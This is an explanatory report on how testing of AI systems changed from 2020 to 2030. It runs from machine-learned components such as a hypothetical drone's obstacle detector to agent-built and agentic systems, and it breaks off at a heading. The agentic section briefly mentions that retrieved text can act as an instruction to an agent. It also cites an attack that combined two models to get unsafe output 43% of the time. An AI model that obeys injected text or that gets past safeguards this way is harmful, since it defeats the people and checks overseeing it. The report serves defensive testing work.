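# Testing and evaluating AI from 2020 to 2030: from AI-enabled to AI-generated systems

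## What is an AI-generated system, and what must testing establish?

Test and evaluation is the part of engineering that checks whether a system does what it should, both before people rely on it and for as long as they use it. Testers gather data on the system's behaviour under stated conditions, and evaluators judge it against stated criteria. Armed forces, aircraft makers, car companies and software firms do this work under different names and with very different levels of formality.

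AI has complicated testing twice since about 2020. First, testers had to judge systems that included machine-learning models, such as those that recognise pedestrians in a car's camera feed. More recently, AI models have begun to draft requirements, write programs, and write the tests that those programs must pass. As a result, a tester may now have to judge a system that contains no AI but whose code no person has read in full.

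A hypothetical delivery drone carries parcels to people's gardens. Its obstacle detector is a neural network that engineers trained on labelled camera images, without writing rules for what a branch looks like. Its landing controller is an ordinary program that reads the altitude sensor, manages the descent and stops the motors at touchdown. Coding agents wrote the controller. An agent is an AI model combined with tools, memory and a control loop, which let it take many steps towards a goal. The finished controller contains no AI, and the same inputs always produce the same outputs.

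Landing software failed on December 16, 2024, when two Amazon delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other at the company's test range in Oregon. The first cut power to its six propellers at 217 feet and the second at 183 feet, according to The Star's *Amazon removed backup landing sensors before drone crashes* (2025). Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries the same Bloomberg story, attributes the shutdowns to faulty readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The readings indicated that the drones were on the ground, so the software stopped the propellers.

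Accounts differ on why the readings were wrong. Bloomberg's story attributes them to rain and says a software update had made the sensors more susceptible to it. Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), found no rain in the area that day, according to its final report. The accounts agree that a software update was involved. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB record, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". None of these accounts attributes the update to AI. The new drone also lacked its predecessor's squat switches, two metal prongs that confirmed contact with the ground. Futurism's *Droning On* quotes Amazon's reply that the reporting was misleading and that nobody should assume the old system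 would have prevented the accident.

### The working concepts

Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, and validation checks that it serves its users' actual purpose. NASA's *Product Validation*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering guidance, describes verification as checking the product against every "shall" statement in the requirements, and validation as testing it in its intended environment, with its intended operators wherever possible.

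Suppose the drone's requirements include "the controller shall stop the motors within half a second of touchdown". Testers can verify that with a stopwatch. To validate the drone, they need to fly it in realistic conditions, such as a sloping garden with a washing line and a dog. If the drone meets every requirement but turns back from every garden with a washing line, it has passed verification but failed validation. NASA treats this as a familiar and expensive outcome, and recommends agreeing early with users on how they will operate the system. The problem gets worse if a model drafted the requirements, because a controller can meet a requirement that is wrong.

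Military testing splits along similar lines. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study on the US Department of the Air Force, describes two traditional phases. Developmental testing checks components, subsystems and their integration against the technical specification and the contract. Operational testing measures whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system, in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. The phases did not overlap. A system that failed developmental testing went back to its designers, and one that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing. The committee judged that this sequence had worked well for most Air Force weapons for 70 years but fails for AI. Engineers have to keep retraining a deployed model as conditions change, so they never have a finished version to pass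 from one phase to the next.

Every test result applies to a test article, the exact version of the component or system being tested. Under NASA's guidance, testers record the version of the product, the version of the expectations they judged it against, and the version and calibration of their equipment. The version matters because landings that a drone made before a software update are evidence about the old software. Engineers therefore rerun earlier tests after a change, a practice known as regression testing.

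Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript code, shows how fine the distinction can be. In May 2026 its creator had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translate it from one programming language (Zig) into another (Rust). *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a fault caused by a line of code that looks almost the same in both languages. The line checks a condition, and the check also registers a file. In Zig the line always runs, but in Rust it runs only in debug builds, which developers use to find errors. The compiler removes it from release builds, which users get, so anyone who tested only the debug build had not tested the program that shipped.

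To call a result right or wrong, testers need a test oracle: whatever decides whether an observed result is acceptable. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define it formally. A test is a sequence *a* of stimuli and observations (feed in altitude readings, watch the motors). An oracle *D* is a partial function from such sequences to true or false, partial because it may give no verdict on some of them. Against it they set a ground truth *G*, an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer and that nobody possesses outside trivial cases. Then:

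- *D* is sound if *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*: whatever it accepts really is acceptable.
- *D* is complete if *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*: it accepts everything that is acceptable.

Suppose the drone's testers accept any landing in which the motors stop while the lidar reads zero. In a crash like Amazon's, *D* would return true and *G* false. This oracle is unsound because it depends on the same sensor as the controller, and one that used a camera on the ground would be better.

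Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications on oracles, from 1978 to 2012, by where the oracle comes from. In 317 of them, it came from a formal specification. Another 245 derived it from something else, such as an earlier version of the system, and 76 relied on obvious failures such as crashes. The remaining 56 dealt with the case where no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge the output. This last case is the difficult one for AI-written software, because a coding agent can produce programs and test inputs far faster than a person can judge the results.

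The operating envelope is the range of conditions that designers intend the system to handle and testers have shown it can handle. For the drone, it might be daylight, wind up to 25 knots, and grass or paving underneath. Tests can miss conditions at the edges of the envelope. Bun's translated version passed the project's whole test suite, more than a million checks, before Sumner merged it. It still turned out to have 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and stopped working, all of which the team has since fixed. One came from a placeholder value that Claude left in the code, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects hit the new limit, which the test suite had never reached. NASA also warns that when a product is reused, its record in the original application does not count as evidence in a different one. Ten thousand good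 landings on last year's drone would therefore not show that a landing controller works on this year's.

Testers also try to keep some distance from builders. The National Academies note that operational testing in the Air Force includes independent evaluations. Sumner says someone else should review code because whoever wrote it wants to see it merged, and he applied this rule to the Bun translation. Separate instances of Claude reviewed each change, given only the change and an instruction to assume that it was wrong. Separation also matters because a builder who has misread a requirement will write a test with the same misreading in it, and the program will pass. A second instance of the same model doesn't see the first one's reasoning, but it has the same training, so it guards better against the author's wish to merge the code than against a shared misreading.

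### The assurance case

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) separates the decision to field a system from both testing and evaluation. An authority, typically outside the test organisation, makes that decision by weighing the evaluators' judgment alongside operational need, cost and schedule. An assurance case supports confidence in the decision. It is a structured argument that links evidence to a claim that the system is acceptable for a given use. It has three elements, which for the landing controller might be as follows.

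- **Claim:** within the stated envelope, the controller does not stop the motors in flight.
- **Evidence:** 20,000 simulated landings and 300 real ones, with no early shutdown.
- **Argument:** the simulator reproduces the lidar's errors, including the rare ones; the landings cover the envelope; the true height came from an instrument other than the lidar; and the software on the delivery fleet is, byte for byte, the software that flew the tests.

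Richard and colleagues think the trouble lies in the argument connecting test evidence to a claim about the fielded system, rather than in the evidence itself. Testers collect evidence from a particular article, under certain conditions, at sampled points and with chosen measures, and it supports the claim only as far as each of these matches operational reality. An organisation can therefore have a clear claim and extensive test results without a sound argument to link them. The researchers reached this view by reviewing 240 documented testing practices, in which they identified eight assumptions that AI agents weaken. They studied agents in military command, which can change while in service, so not all of their analysis applies to a fixed program like the controller. The three-part structure of claim, argument and evidence does apply, and it predates their paper.

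Tests only sample a program's behaviour, so engineers have always relied on what they know about the builders to judge the behaviour they haven't tested. They could assume that the people who wrote a landing controller understood what a touchdown is, had built landing software before, and would not have switched from feet to metres without telling anyone. If coding agents wrote the controller, testers have to find evidence for these assumptions or do without them.

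### Two definitions and a three-stage history

In June 2026, the systems engineers Tyler Cody and Peter Beling proposed the term "AI-generated system" for this situation. They start from the AI-enabled system, which depends materially on one or more AI components for its operational capability. People still produce most of its requirements, architecture, interfaces, software and assurance case by conventional engineering. In an AI-generated system, AI is an operational component and is also used to create or modify the system's artifacts. An artifact is any product of engineering work, such as a requirement, model, program, test or report.

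Under the second definition, testers judge the provenance of each artifact as well as the system's behaviour. Provenance is the record of where an artifact came from, what made it and who approved it. Testers also need to know whether the generation pipeline is stable. The pipeline consists of the models, prompts, tools, data and human approvals that produce the artifacts. Cody and Beling even count it as part of the system that engineers must assure. They state that the distinction is a systems-engineering abstraction and has no statutory standing.

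They place the two definitions in a history of the decade. In 2020 assessment covered the model: how it behaved, how it depended on its training data, how often it failed and in what conditions. By 2025 assessment covered the system in use, including the people who worked with it, how much they trusted it, and how it adapted over its life. By 2030, they expect, testers will also have to assess the pipeline that made the system. Each stage adds to the earlier ones, so a tester in 2030 will still have to measure the model.

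How reliable this history is depends on the stage. For the first two, Cody and Beling rely heavily on workshop reports from the Systems Engineering Research Center, a US research organisation, which record what researchers were discussing. Practice lagged behind those discussions. In 2023 the National Academies found that the Air Force had not yet developed a standard, repeatable process for integrating and testing AI, and one speaker told the committee that his colleagues were "not classically trained" for the work. The 2030 stage is a forecast. The commercial team behind Bun had already reached that stage by May 2026, but faults in its software mostly waste developers' time, so its example is weak evidence about when aircraft makers will follow.

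### Testing the definition

Read literally, the second definition requires AI in operation as well as in creation, so it excludes a system made up only of ordinary code that agents wrote. Yet Cody and Beling also expect many future systems to be AI-generated whether or not anyone brands their function as AI, and their closing restatement of the idea mentions only the processes that produce the artifacts. The literal reading could fit their expectation if the unbranded systems contain AI somewhere, but it would still exclude systems whose only AI is in the pipeline that produced them. That seems a poor result for a term meant to direct attention to pipelines.

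It is simpler to ask two separate questions: does AI operate inside the delivered system, and did AI help to create it?

Bun provides examples of three of the four combinations. Sumner spent a year writing the initial version himself, before language models could help. Claude wrote the Rust version. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on Bun, and Sumner reports that its releases since June 17, 2026 use the Rust version. Because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, independent evidence is useful. Willison (2026) found in his own copy of Claude Code a Bun version number later than any official release at the time, which fits Sumner's account. The example of the fourth combination is Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing surveillance imagery with machine learning. The National Academies cite it as a case of AI added to a system already in the field.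 It began in 2017, well before coding agents.

| | People created it | AI helped to create it |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI in operation** | Conventional system: the initial version of Bun | AI-generated system: the Rust version of Bun |
| **AI in operation** | AI-enabled system: Project Maven in its early years | AI-generated system with AI in operation: Claude Code since June 2026 |

The right-hand column is still very broad. Cody and Beling set no threshold, so it includes both a system in which a model edited one test and a system that a model wrote from end to end. Classifying each artifact instead of the whole system solves most of this problem. It also suits the drone, whose detector and landing controller need quite different testing. The drone as a whole belongs in the bottom right cell, but its detector, if people engineered it, belongs at the bottom left, and its landing controller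 belongs at the top right.

### What testers must establish for the drone

For the obstacle detector, testers need to know:

- how often it misses an obstacle, by type of obstacle, as a rate with a margin of uncertainty (a wire, a bare branch and a child are different problems);
- which light, weather and surroundings the training and test images covered, since the National Academies consider it certain that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data;
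- what a miss or a false alarm does to the flight, which depends on the drone's speed and braking as much as on the network.

The controller needs no error rate of that kind for a fixed input, because it responds the same way each time. The questions about it concern the specification, the tests and the origin of the code:

- whether the requirements are right, and whether someone can trace each of them, including any that a model drafted, to a need that a user or a regulator actually has;
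- whether the code meets those requirements when the sensors are wrong as well as when they are right;
- whether the tests reach the edges of the envelope, since Cody and Beling warn that a generated test set may merely restate normal behaviour;
- whether the tests and the oracle have a source other than the agents that wrote the code;
- which models, prompts, tools and approvals produced this version, and which results still count once the agents have changed it.

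The whole aircraft needs testing too. Amazon describes two tests of its own drone that would suit the invented one. In one, software stops a motor in flight to verify that the drone can stay up and return. In the other, testers disable the primary flight computer to verify that the backup takes over. Amazon repeats both at different points of a mission, including right after launch and at the moment of delivery. The invented drone needs at least one more test, because its two unusual parts, the detector and the controller, can each pass alone and still conflict. For example, the detector may report a dog underneath when the controller is a second away from stopping the motors. One signal has to take priority, and if the agents decided which one while writing the code, the testers may be the first people to find out.

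## What did machine-learned components change about testing?

To find out why the drone's landing controller stopped the motors, an engineer can look for the line of code responsible. The obstacle detector also has code, but reading it reveals little about what the detector will do. The code defines a neural network and a procedure for adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, until it makes few mistakes on labelled photographs. Training with the same code on different photographs produces a different detector. A computer-vision model can have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and they generally have no straightforward interpretation.

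Regression tests lose some of their value too. When a landing from 30 metres works, a programmer can usually expect one from 31 metres to work, because both run through the same lines of code. A learned detector may find a branch in one photograph and miss it in another taken in slightly different light. The Department of Defense lists this sensitivity to small changes among its reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It treats older kinds of AI, such as expert systems that follow rules written by people, as ordinary software. The difficulty comes from learning, so the label "AI" doesn't reliably show which systems have it.

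### The argument in 2020

Freeman (2020), in *Test and Evaluation for Artificial Intelligence*, argued that decisions made by statistical models must still be testable, repeatable and auditable. She also wanted engineers to understand how such models fail and how to limit the damage. Her idea of assurance covered the data as well as the algorithm, because either can contain weaknesses introduced by accident or on purpose. On this view, a batch of mislabelled photographs is a product defect, like a bug in the code.

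*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, divides testing into four steps: identifying the system's tasks, choosing measurable outcomes, identifying the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and picking test points that support inferences about performance across those conditions. The researchers thought AI left these steps intact but made the usual techniques for each less effective.

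The last step is the hardest with a learned model. An engineer who has measured a wing's lift at 200 and 220 knots can estimate it at 210, because aerodynamic theory describes how lift changes with speed. Nobody has an equivalent theory to predict how a detector tested on oak and beech branches will perform on willow. Porter and colleagues therefore wanted testers to find out what drives a system's decisions before measuring its performance. They also wanted testers to have the right to inspect a system's internals, since proprietary claims had already prevented this for several systems. Even identifying which programmes involved AI was difficult. When the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked acquisition programmes whether they did, it got no responses, although its own count was several hundred.

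The National Security Commission on AI, a US advisory body, went further in March 2021. The National Academies quote its conclusion that "an entirely new type of T&E will be needed". The techniques that testers actually use fit the milder view of Porter and colleagues better, since most of them come from statistics or conventional software testing. The commission was on firmer ground in asking for testing to continue after a system enters service. (Freeman helped to review Porter and colleagues' paper and co-wrote the survey of methods discussed below, so the agreement among the three works is not fully independent.)

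### The Air Force study and what followed

The National Academies' 2023 study of the Air Force shows that little of this had reached practice. The Air Force had not acquired modern AI through its standard process for major programmes. Its AI work consisted of research projects, demonstrations and additions to existing systems. These projects had concentrated on models that interpret images and language, and had not yet fully addressed whole-system testing. The Pentagon's operational test office had published no formal guidance on AI for the department.

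The committee also found it hard to say what testers should test against. Requirements for conventional weapons describe fixed behaviour, but a learned system's behaviour is probabilistic and may change as the system takes in more data. A requirement that made sense at the start may therefore not describe the system engineers end up with.

The National Academies were sceptical of much of the research on deliberate attacks, such as small changes to an image that fool a model. The attacks that researchers studied needed unrestricted access to the model, which the committee thought an enemy was unlikely to get. But some attacks work even when the model's details are secret, according to another chapter of the study. Defences stopped known attacks but not new ones, and more robust models often seemed to perform worse.

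Some of the gaps have since narrowed. In February 2025, the Department of Defense's guidebook gave developmental testers common guidance. It advises them to join a project early and supplement physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematics to establish what a system can and cannot do. It leaves generative AI to a later edition. The committee had also told the Air Force to follow the drafting of an international technical report on AI and functional safety. That report came out in 2024, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites it.

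### Testing the model on its own

*Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) divides testing and evaluation into three stages: the model as a separate component, its integration and deployment, and maintenance once the system is in service. Most of the research it surveys across the three stages concerns the first.

At the component stage, the test article is the trained model. Engineers show it photographs they kept out of training and count its mistakes. They often report recall, the share of real obstacles the detector found, and precision, the share of its alarms that were right.

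Machine-learned components are held to a different rule for passing than ordinary software. An ordinary controller goes back to its developers if it fails one test in its suite. Nobody expects a machine-learned detector to get every photograph right, so it passes if its overall score exceeds a threshold that the engineers chose.

For these photographs, the labels serve as the oracle. Testers also want to try images that nobody has labelled, and they have two main ways of doing so:

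- In metamorphic testing, they check a relation that should hold between two outputs. If the detector finds a branch in a photograph, it should also find it in the mirror image. Testers can spot a failure this way without a label, but a detector that misses the branch both times satisfies the relation.
- In differential testing, they give the same image to several models built for the same job and investigate any disagreement. If all the models make the same mistake, nobody notices.

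Both methods find real faults. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite a team that found critical errors in a self-driving system's obstacle-perception module by combining metamorphic testing with fuzzing, which feeds a program random and unexpected inputs.

Machine-learned components make it harder to decide when tests are sufficient. Developers of critical software measure which statements and branches their tests have run. Researchers tried to copy this with neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a test set activates. Later studies found little or no correlation between neuron coverage and the quality of the tests, and test cases generated to raise coverage were sometimes unrealistic. Testers get firmer answers from two older methods, counting failures in a sample and covering combinations of conditions.

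### How many trials without a miss?

Suppose the detector misses an obstacle with probability *p* on each approach. A trained detector normally gives the same answer whenever it sees the same image, so the randomness comes from which obstacles the drone meets. (AI agents also vary from run to run.) The probability of one approach without a miss is 1 − *p*, so the probability of *n* independent approaches without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

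Testers want to rule out a miss rate of *p* or worse. They choose a small probability α, the risk they will accept of passing a detector that is really that bad, and fly enough approaches to make a clean run that unlikely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

*n* ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − *p*)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. To show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = 2,994.2 approaches, which they round up to 2,995. For a miss rate below 1 in 100, they need 299. When *p* is small, the number needed is about 3/*p*.

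The 95% describes the test procedure. A detector that misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 would get through 2,995 approaches without a miss slightly less than 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that a detector with a clean run is good enough, which also depends on how good testers had reason to think it was before the test.

Good detectors often fail this test. One that misses 1 obstacle in 2,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of a run with no misses. Even one that misses 1 in 10,000 fails about a quarter of the time. Testers can plan from the start to allow a single miss, but that takes about 4,740 approaches. A run with no misses also doesn't rule out false alarms. A detector that reported an obstacle everywhere would never miss one, so testers need separate trials over clear ground.

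The calculation rests on three assumptions, and real test programmes can easily break all of them.

The trials must be independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second collects 2,995 images in about 100 seconds, but if they all show the same branch, they amount to little more than one trial. Repeated flights can have the same problem. Suppose testers fly 30 approaches in each of 100 gardens and see no misses. If success depends entirely on the garden, they have 100 independent trials instead of 3,000, and can claim only that the miss rate is below about 3%. The effective number of trials is probably somewhere between 100 and 3,000, but testers can't estimate it from a run with no misses.

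The test conditions must represent those in the field, because the miss rate is an average over the obstacles the testers chose. If 30 of the 2,995 approaches involved wires, a test with no misses supports only the claim that the detector misses fewer than about 1 wire in 10.

The test article must also stay unchanged. If engineers retrain the network after 2,000 approaches, the count, strictly speaking, restarts at zero unless they can justify keeping some of the earlier evidence.

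Showing that a miss rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a miss. Running that many is impractical, so testers turn to simulators and then have to show that the simulators are realistic. Some systems are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. For these, Porter and colleagues suggest a method based on how junior doctors are trained. The system learns all its skills but enters service using only the least risky one, under supervision, while recording what it would have done with the others. The drone might start by delivering to open fields, with a person watching, and log the decisions it would have made in gardens.

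### Covering combinations of conditions

A random sample can miss rare combinations of conditions, such as a wire at dusk in the rain. Suppose testers list ten conditions that might affect the detector, including light, rain, obstacle type and approach speed, and give each three levels. That makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, too many to test in flight.

Combinatorial testing covers every combination of levels for each small group of conditions. Ten conditions with three levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair can be set in nine ways, which makes 405 combinations. Each flight covers 45 of them, so the theoretical minimum is nine flights. In practice, a well-designed set needs about 15.

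Fifteen flights chosen to cover pairs of conditions are a poor substitute for all 59,049 when testing a detector. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite evidence that interactions among six or fewer features trigger most software failures. That supports combinatorial testing in general, but pairs are only the smallest of these interactions. If the detector fails only on wires at dusk in the rain, three conditions must occur together to trigger the failure. The ten conditions have 3,240 such triples of values, and 15 flights can include at most 1,800 of them, so at least 44% go untested.

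Pairwise coverage also gives little information about how often a detector fails. A detector that misses one wire in ten at dusk will probably pass a single flight. Testers can repeat the set of 15 flights 299 times in different gardens, for a total of 4,485 flights, which tests every pair at least 299 times. If there are no misses and the trials are independent, they can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate for any one pair is below 1 in 100.

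Repeating tests, however many times, does not cover a condition that is missing from the list. Testers who set rain to "none", "light" and "heavy" may never think to test with a drop of water left on the lens after the rain has stopped.

Engineers can do the same counting on photographs they already have. This measure is called combinatorial coverage, and a test set that contains 324 of the 405 pairs has 80% pairwise coverage. An extension of the measure compares two datasets to find combinations that appear in only one, such as netting at dusk in the test photographs but not in the training ones. Chandrasekaran and colleagues object that comparing training and test data ignores the environment where the system will work. Once the drone is making real deliveries, testers could partly meet this objection by adding images from them to the comparison.

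### Distribution shift and the held-out dataset

Engineers commonly create a held-out dataset by setting aside a random part of the photographs they collected. The held-out photographs therefore come from the same cameras, seasons and gardens as the training data, and the model's score on them estimates how well it would do on similar photographs. Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of inputs a model was trained on and the mix it receives in use.

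A model's accuracy can fall a long way without any change to the model. Suppose 90% of the photographs in the held-out dataset show summer and 10% show winter, and the detector is right on 99% of the summer ones and 80% of the winter ones. Its overall accuracy is 97.1%. In a region where half the deliveries take place in winter, it would be 89.5%. Testers who know the detector's accuracy for each season can predict this drop before the drone flies there, but they can't predict its accuracy in snow if none of the photographs shows any.

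The National Academies note that theory cannot reliably predict how a learned model will perform in a new environment. They add that tests in controlled conditions give over-optimistic results, while tests in the open can put bystanders at risk. Chandrasekaran and colleagues object that the usual metrics measure how well a model has learned, or even memorised, and that people then assume it can do the job.

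The practice persists partly because it is convenient. Most machine-learning libraries can evaluate a model, but Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues point out in *MLTEing Models* (2023) that testing requirements beyond accuracy on held-out data still takes considerable manual work. Held-out accuracy is much more useful for rejecting models than for accepting them, since a detector that fails on familiar photographs is unlikely to do better on unfamiliar ones.

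### From the model to the aircraft

In the second stage, engineers build the model into the product, and the version they build in may differ from the one they tested. A drone's computer is small, so engineers might quantise the detector, which means storing its parameters at lower precision to save memory and computation. They might also convert it to another file format. Either step can change its outputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite a study of 304 deployment faults that developers had discussed online, 185 of which arose during conversion or integration.

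Testers can run the original and the quantised detector on the same photographs and compare the results. Some disagreement is inevitable at lower precision, so they have to decide which differences count as faults. They also need to repeat the robustness and speed measurements, because good results for the original may not hold for the quantised version.

A component's accuracy score can mislead because it doesn't measure speed. A drone flying at 10 metres per second travels two metres in 200 milliseconds. If the quantised detector takes 200 milliseconds longer than the original to report a branch, the drone may have too little room to brake, even if both detectors are equally accurate. Maffey and colleagues describe a common version of this failure, in which data scientists deliver a model that is accurate enough but too slow for the product. They propose that model developers and their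 customers first agree on accuracy goals and test against them, then agree on what the host system needs, such as robustness and running costs, and test again. The proposal is sensible, but they had not evaluated it empirically when they published it.

Integration tests also need inputs that the detector's developers didn't plan for, such as images at the wrong resolution from a replacement camera. Cody (2025) recommends building test harnesses that connect the learned component to the subsystem, system and environment around it, though he says standard designs for them still need to be developed.

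Testing gets harder when one learned model in a product depends on another. The drone might pass its detector's output to a second network that predicts where a dog will run. Retraining the detector could make the second network's predictions worse, even if the detector itself has improved. Developers might retest everything, but in 2023 Chandrasekaran and colleagues knew of no research on how to test such arrangements efficiently.

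### After deployment

The data a system encounters in service keeps changing, which is called drift. Data drift is a change in the inputs themselves, such as when trees in gardens lose their leaves. Concept drift is a change in the relation between an input and the right answer. For example, a blue sheet on a lawn might nearly always lie on grass in March and nearly always cover a paddling pool in July, so it would no longer be safe to land there even though the photograph looks the same.

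Data drift is easier to detect than concept drift, because software can compare the statistics of new images with those of the training set without labels. Concept drift may leave the images looking normal, so someone has to find out what the right answers were. This is difficult when, for example, a drone misses a branch but flies past it unharmed, because it gets no signal that it made a mistake.

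Self-driving car companies have a partial solution. The National Academies describe fleets that selectively record data when the AI and the human driver disagree, which gives engineers likely mistakes to label and learn from. A delivery drone has no driver, so its makers would need another source of disagreement, such as a second sensor. Many military units work without a fast data connection, so they may have to retrain and retest models in the field on whatever computers they have with them.

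Monitoring tools are still unreliable. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that many drift detectors raise too many false alarms, and that tuning them to react quickly may make this worse. Some organisations don't monitor their models at all. Test data also need maintenance, because last year's test set may not reflect current conditions.

When engineers retrain a detector to deal with drift, they need to compare the new version with the old one photograph by photograph as well as by overall score. Suppose the old version made 500 mistakes on 10,000 photographs and the new one makes 400. The new version may have corrected 300 old mistakes and made 200 new ones. If most of the new mistakes involve washing lines, the update has made the drone worse for people who have them.

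## How can a fielded system built on generative AI be tested?

An obstacle detector has a narrow task, so testers can check its output against labelled photographs. Generative AI produces text, code and plans, and one request may have hundreds of acceptable answers that nobody has labelled in advance.

Suppose the delivery company adds a dispatch agent built on a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots. Each morning the agent reads the orders, checks the weather, looks up which drones are charged, asks customers about washing lines and proposes a schedule. It keeps notes from one day to the next. A human dispatcher approves or changes the schedule. Testers want to know whether the whole system, including the dispatcher, delivers parcels safely, and the language model's benchmark scores give only a small part of the answer.

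### The model, the agent and the deployed system

Richard and colleagues distinguish three levels in their study of military agents. The model interprets information and chooses actions. The agent is the model plus its scaffolding, which is the tools, memory and control loop around it. The deployed system consists of the agents, their operators and the organisation they work in.

The same model can perform very differently in agents with different scaffolds. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three openly available models with two scaffolds on SWE-Bench-Verified, which uses unit tests to check whether an agent has solved each of 500 issues from real software projects. Devstral-2 resolved 63.5% of the issues with a minimal scaffold and 34.9% with a more elaborate one. DeepSWE-preview resolved 31.4% and 34.4%, respectively. Devstral-2 therefore looks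 twice as good as DeepSWE-preview with the minimal scaffold but about equal with the elaborate one, so its score means little unless one knows which scaffold was used.

Test results also change when agents are combined. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, although each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. Combined agents can also fail without an attacker. In one of their military scenarios, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound on its own, but the plans are based on different force positions and timelines, and the conflict appears only when another agent combines them.

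The research on automation that Richard and colleagues review finds that more automation improves routine performance but leaves operators less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation fails. A test of the agent alone can't show this. Good results for the whole system don't show that the agent is reliable either. If the dispatch system has an excellent record, an experienced dispatcher may have been catching the agent's mistakes, in which case results will get worse when she is away.

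### What established tests assume

To find out where existing methods fail, Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies. For each of the 240 practices in these documents, they asked what must be true of a system for the practice to work. They kept an assumption only if a method's description stated or directly implied it. They also interviewed a dozen people from military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy, whom they found through personal contacts. This work produced eight assumptions, which are listed below with an explanation of how an agent weakens each.

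| Established tests assume that | With an agent |
|---|---|
| testers can divide behaviour into classes and try a sample from each | the agent composes new sequences of actions, and similar requests can lead to very different ones |
| testers can specify the inputs when they design the test | the agent chooses its own sources as it runs, and text it retrieves can act as an instruction |
| the list of connected tools and services is fixed before deployment | the agent may gain tools and subagents later |
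| repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | each step feeds the next, so variation builds up |
| results stay valid until someone declares a change | memory alters behaviour with no new version to declare |
| the objective stays the same throughout | the agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| tests of components remain a reliable guide after assembly | one agent's generated text becomes another agent's input |
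| an operator understands the system and has the authority and time to stop it | the system is harder to predict, works faster and gives the operator more to watch |

The approach in the top row can fail in military resource planning. Suppose an agent proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main force an hour before that force attacks. A tester who sorts outputs by type would put both in the class "unit reassignment" and might sample only the harmless one.

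Richard and colleagues derived the table by reasoning about how agents work and ran no experiments to test it. They read public documents, so classified programmes or the informal habits of good testers may already deal with some of these problems. For repeatability, direct measurements support their argument.

### The claims that remain

For the first seven assumptions, Richard and colleagues derive ten claims that an assurance case might need to support. They then look for methods that could supply the evidence.

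1. The agent has a bounded role and context. Car makers declare the roads, speeds and weather that an automated vehicle can handle, but military operations are harder to describe in advance.
2. Evaluators can recognise an unsafe or invalid plan even when the final answer looks acceptable. They have to review the steps, which is expensive.
3. Software checks high-consequence actions against written rules before the agent can carry them out. A goal in ordinary language is usually too vague to check this way.
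4. Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation. Repeated runs give them a baseline, although a steady average can hide severe instability on particular tasks.
5. Testers can trace a change to its cause and judge whether it was justified. Logs show which memories the agent used but not which one mattered, so testers may have to alter the memories systematically and rerun the task.
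6. Authorised corrections reach every part of the system in time. Old and corrected facts can sit side by side in memory, and subagents may hold copies.
7. Testers have re-established confidence in the assembled agents, and have measured how far the assembly departs from what component tests predicted. They can rerun the same scenarios with the agents arranged differently.
8. Testers can observe and characterise the messages between agents. By distorting messages on purpose, they can learn which links amplify the damage.
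9. Testers can trace a failure to its origin and describe how errors spread. Planting known faults helps, but checks at each handover catch malformed messages and miss well-formed wrong ones.
10. Testers can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the assembly. The proposed monitors rely on thresholds that nobody has validated.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim about a whole system, such as "the dispatch system is safe". Four narrower kinds of claim remain supportable if the methods mature: a bounded role, correctness judged along the agent's whole path, rules that software enforces, and a measured range of variation between runs. For the dispatch agent, they might read:

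- the agent schedules flights from one depot, in winds up to 25 knots, for a dispatcher to approve;
- reviewers examined the agent's steps as well as its schedules, and found no unsafe plan behind an acceptable schedule;
- separate software refuses any flight over a school;
- across 20 runs of the same morning, the number of late parcels varied by no more than three.

Even these claims depend on methods that often exist only as preprints, without validation in military command.

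None of the ten claims covers the eighth assumption. Richard and colleagues leave supervision by operators largely unassessed, because evidence on it requires experiments with people and a measured baseline of the system's normal behavior. This gap is serious because in June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of agents that will scan intelligence and present options to commanders, and promised both oversight and rigorous testing.

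### Fifty steps at 99% reliability

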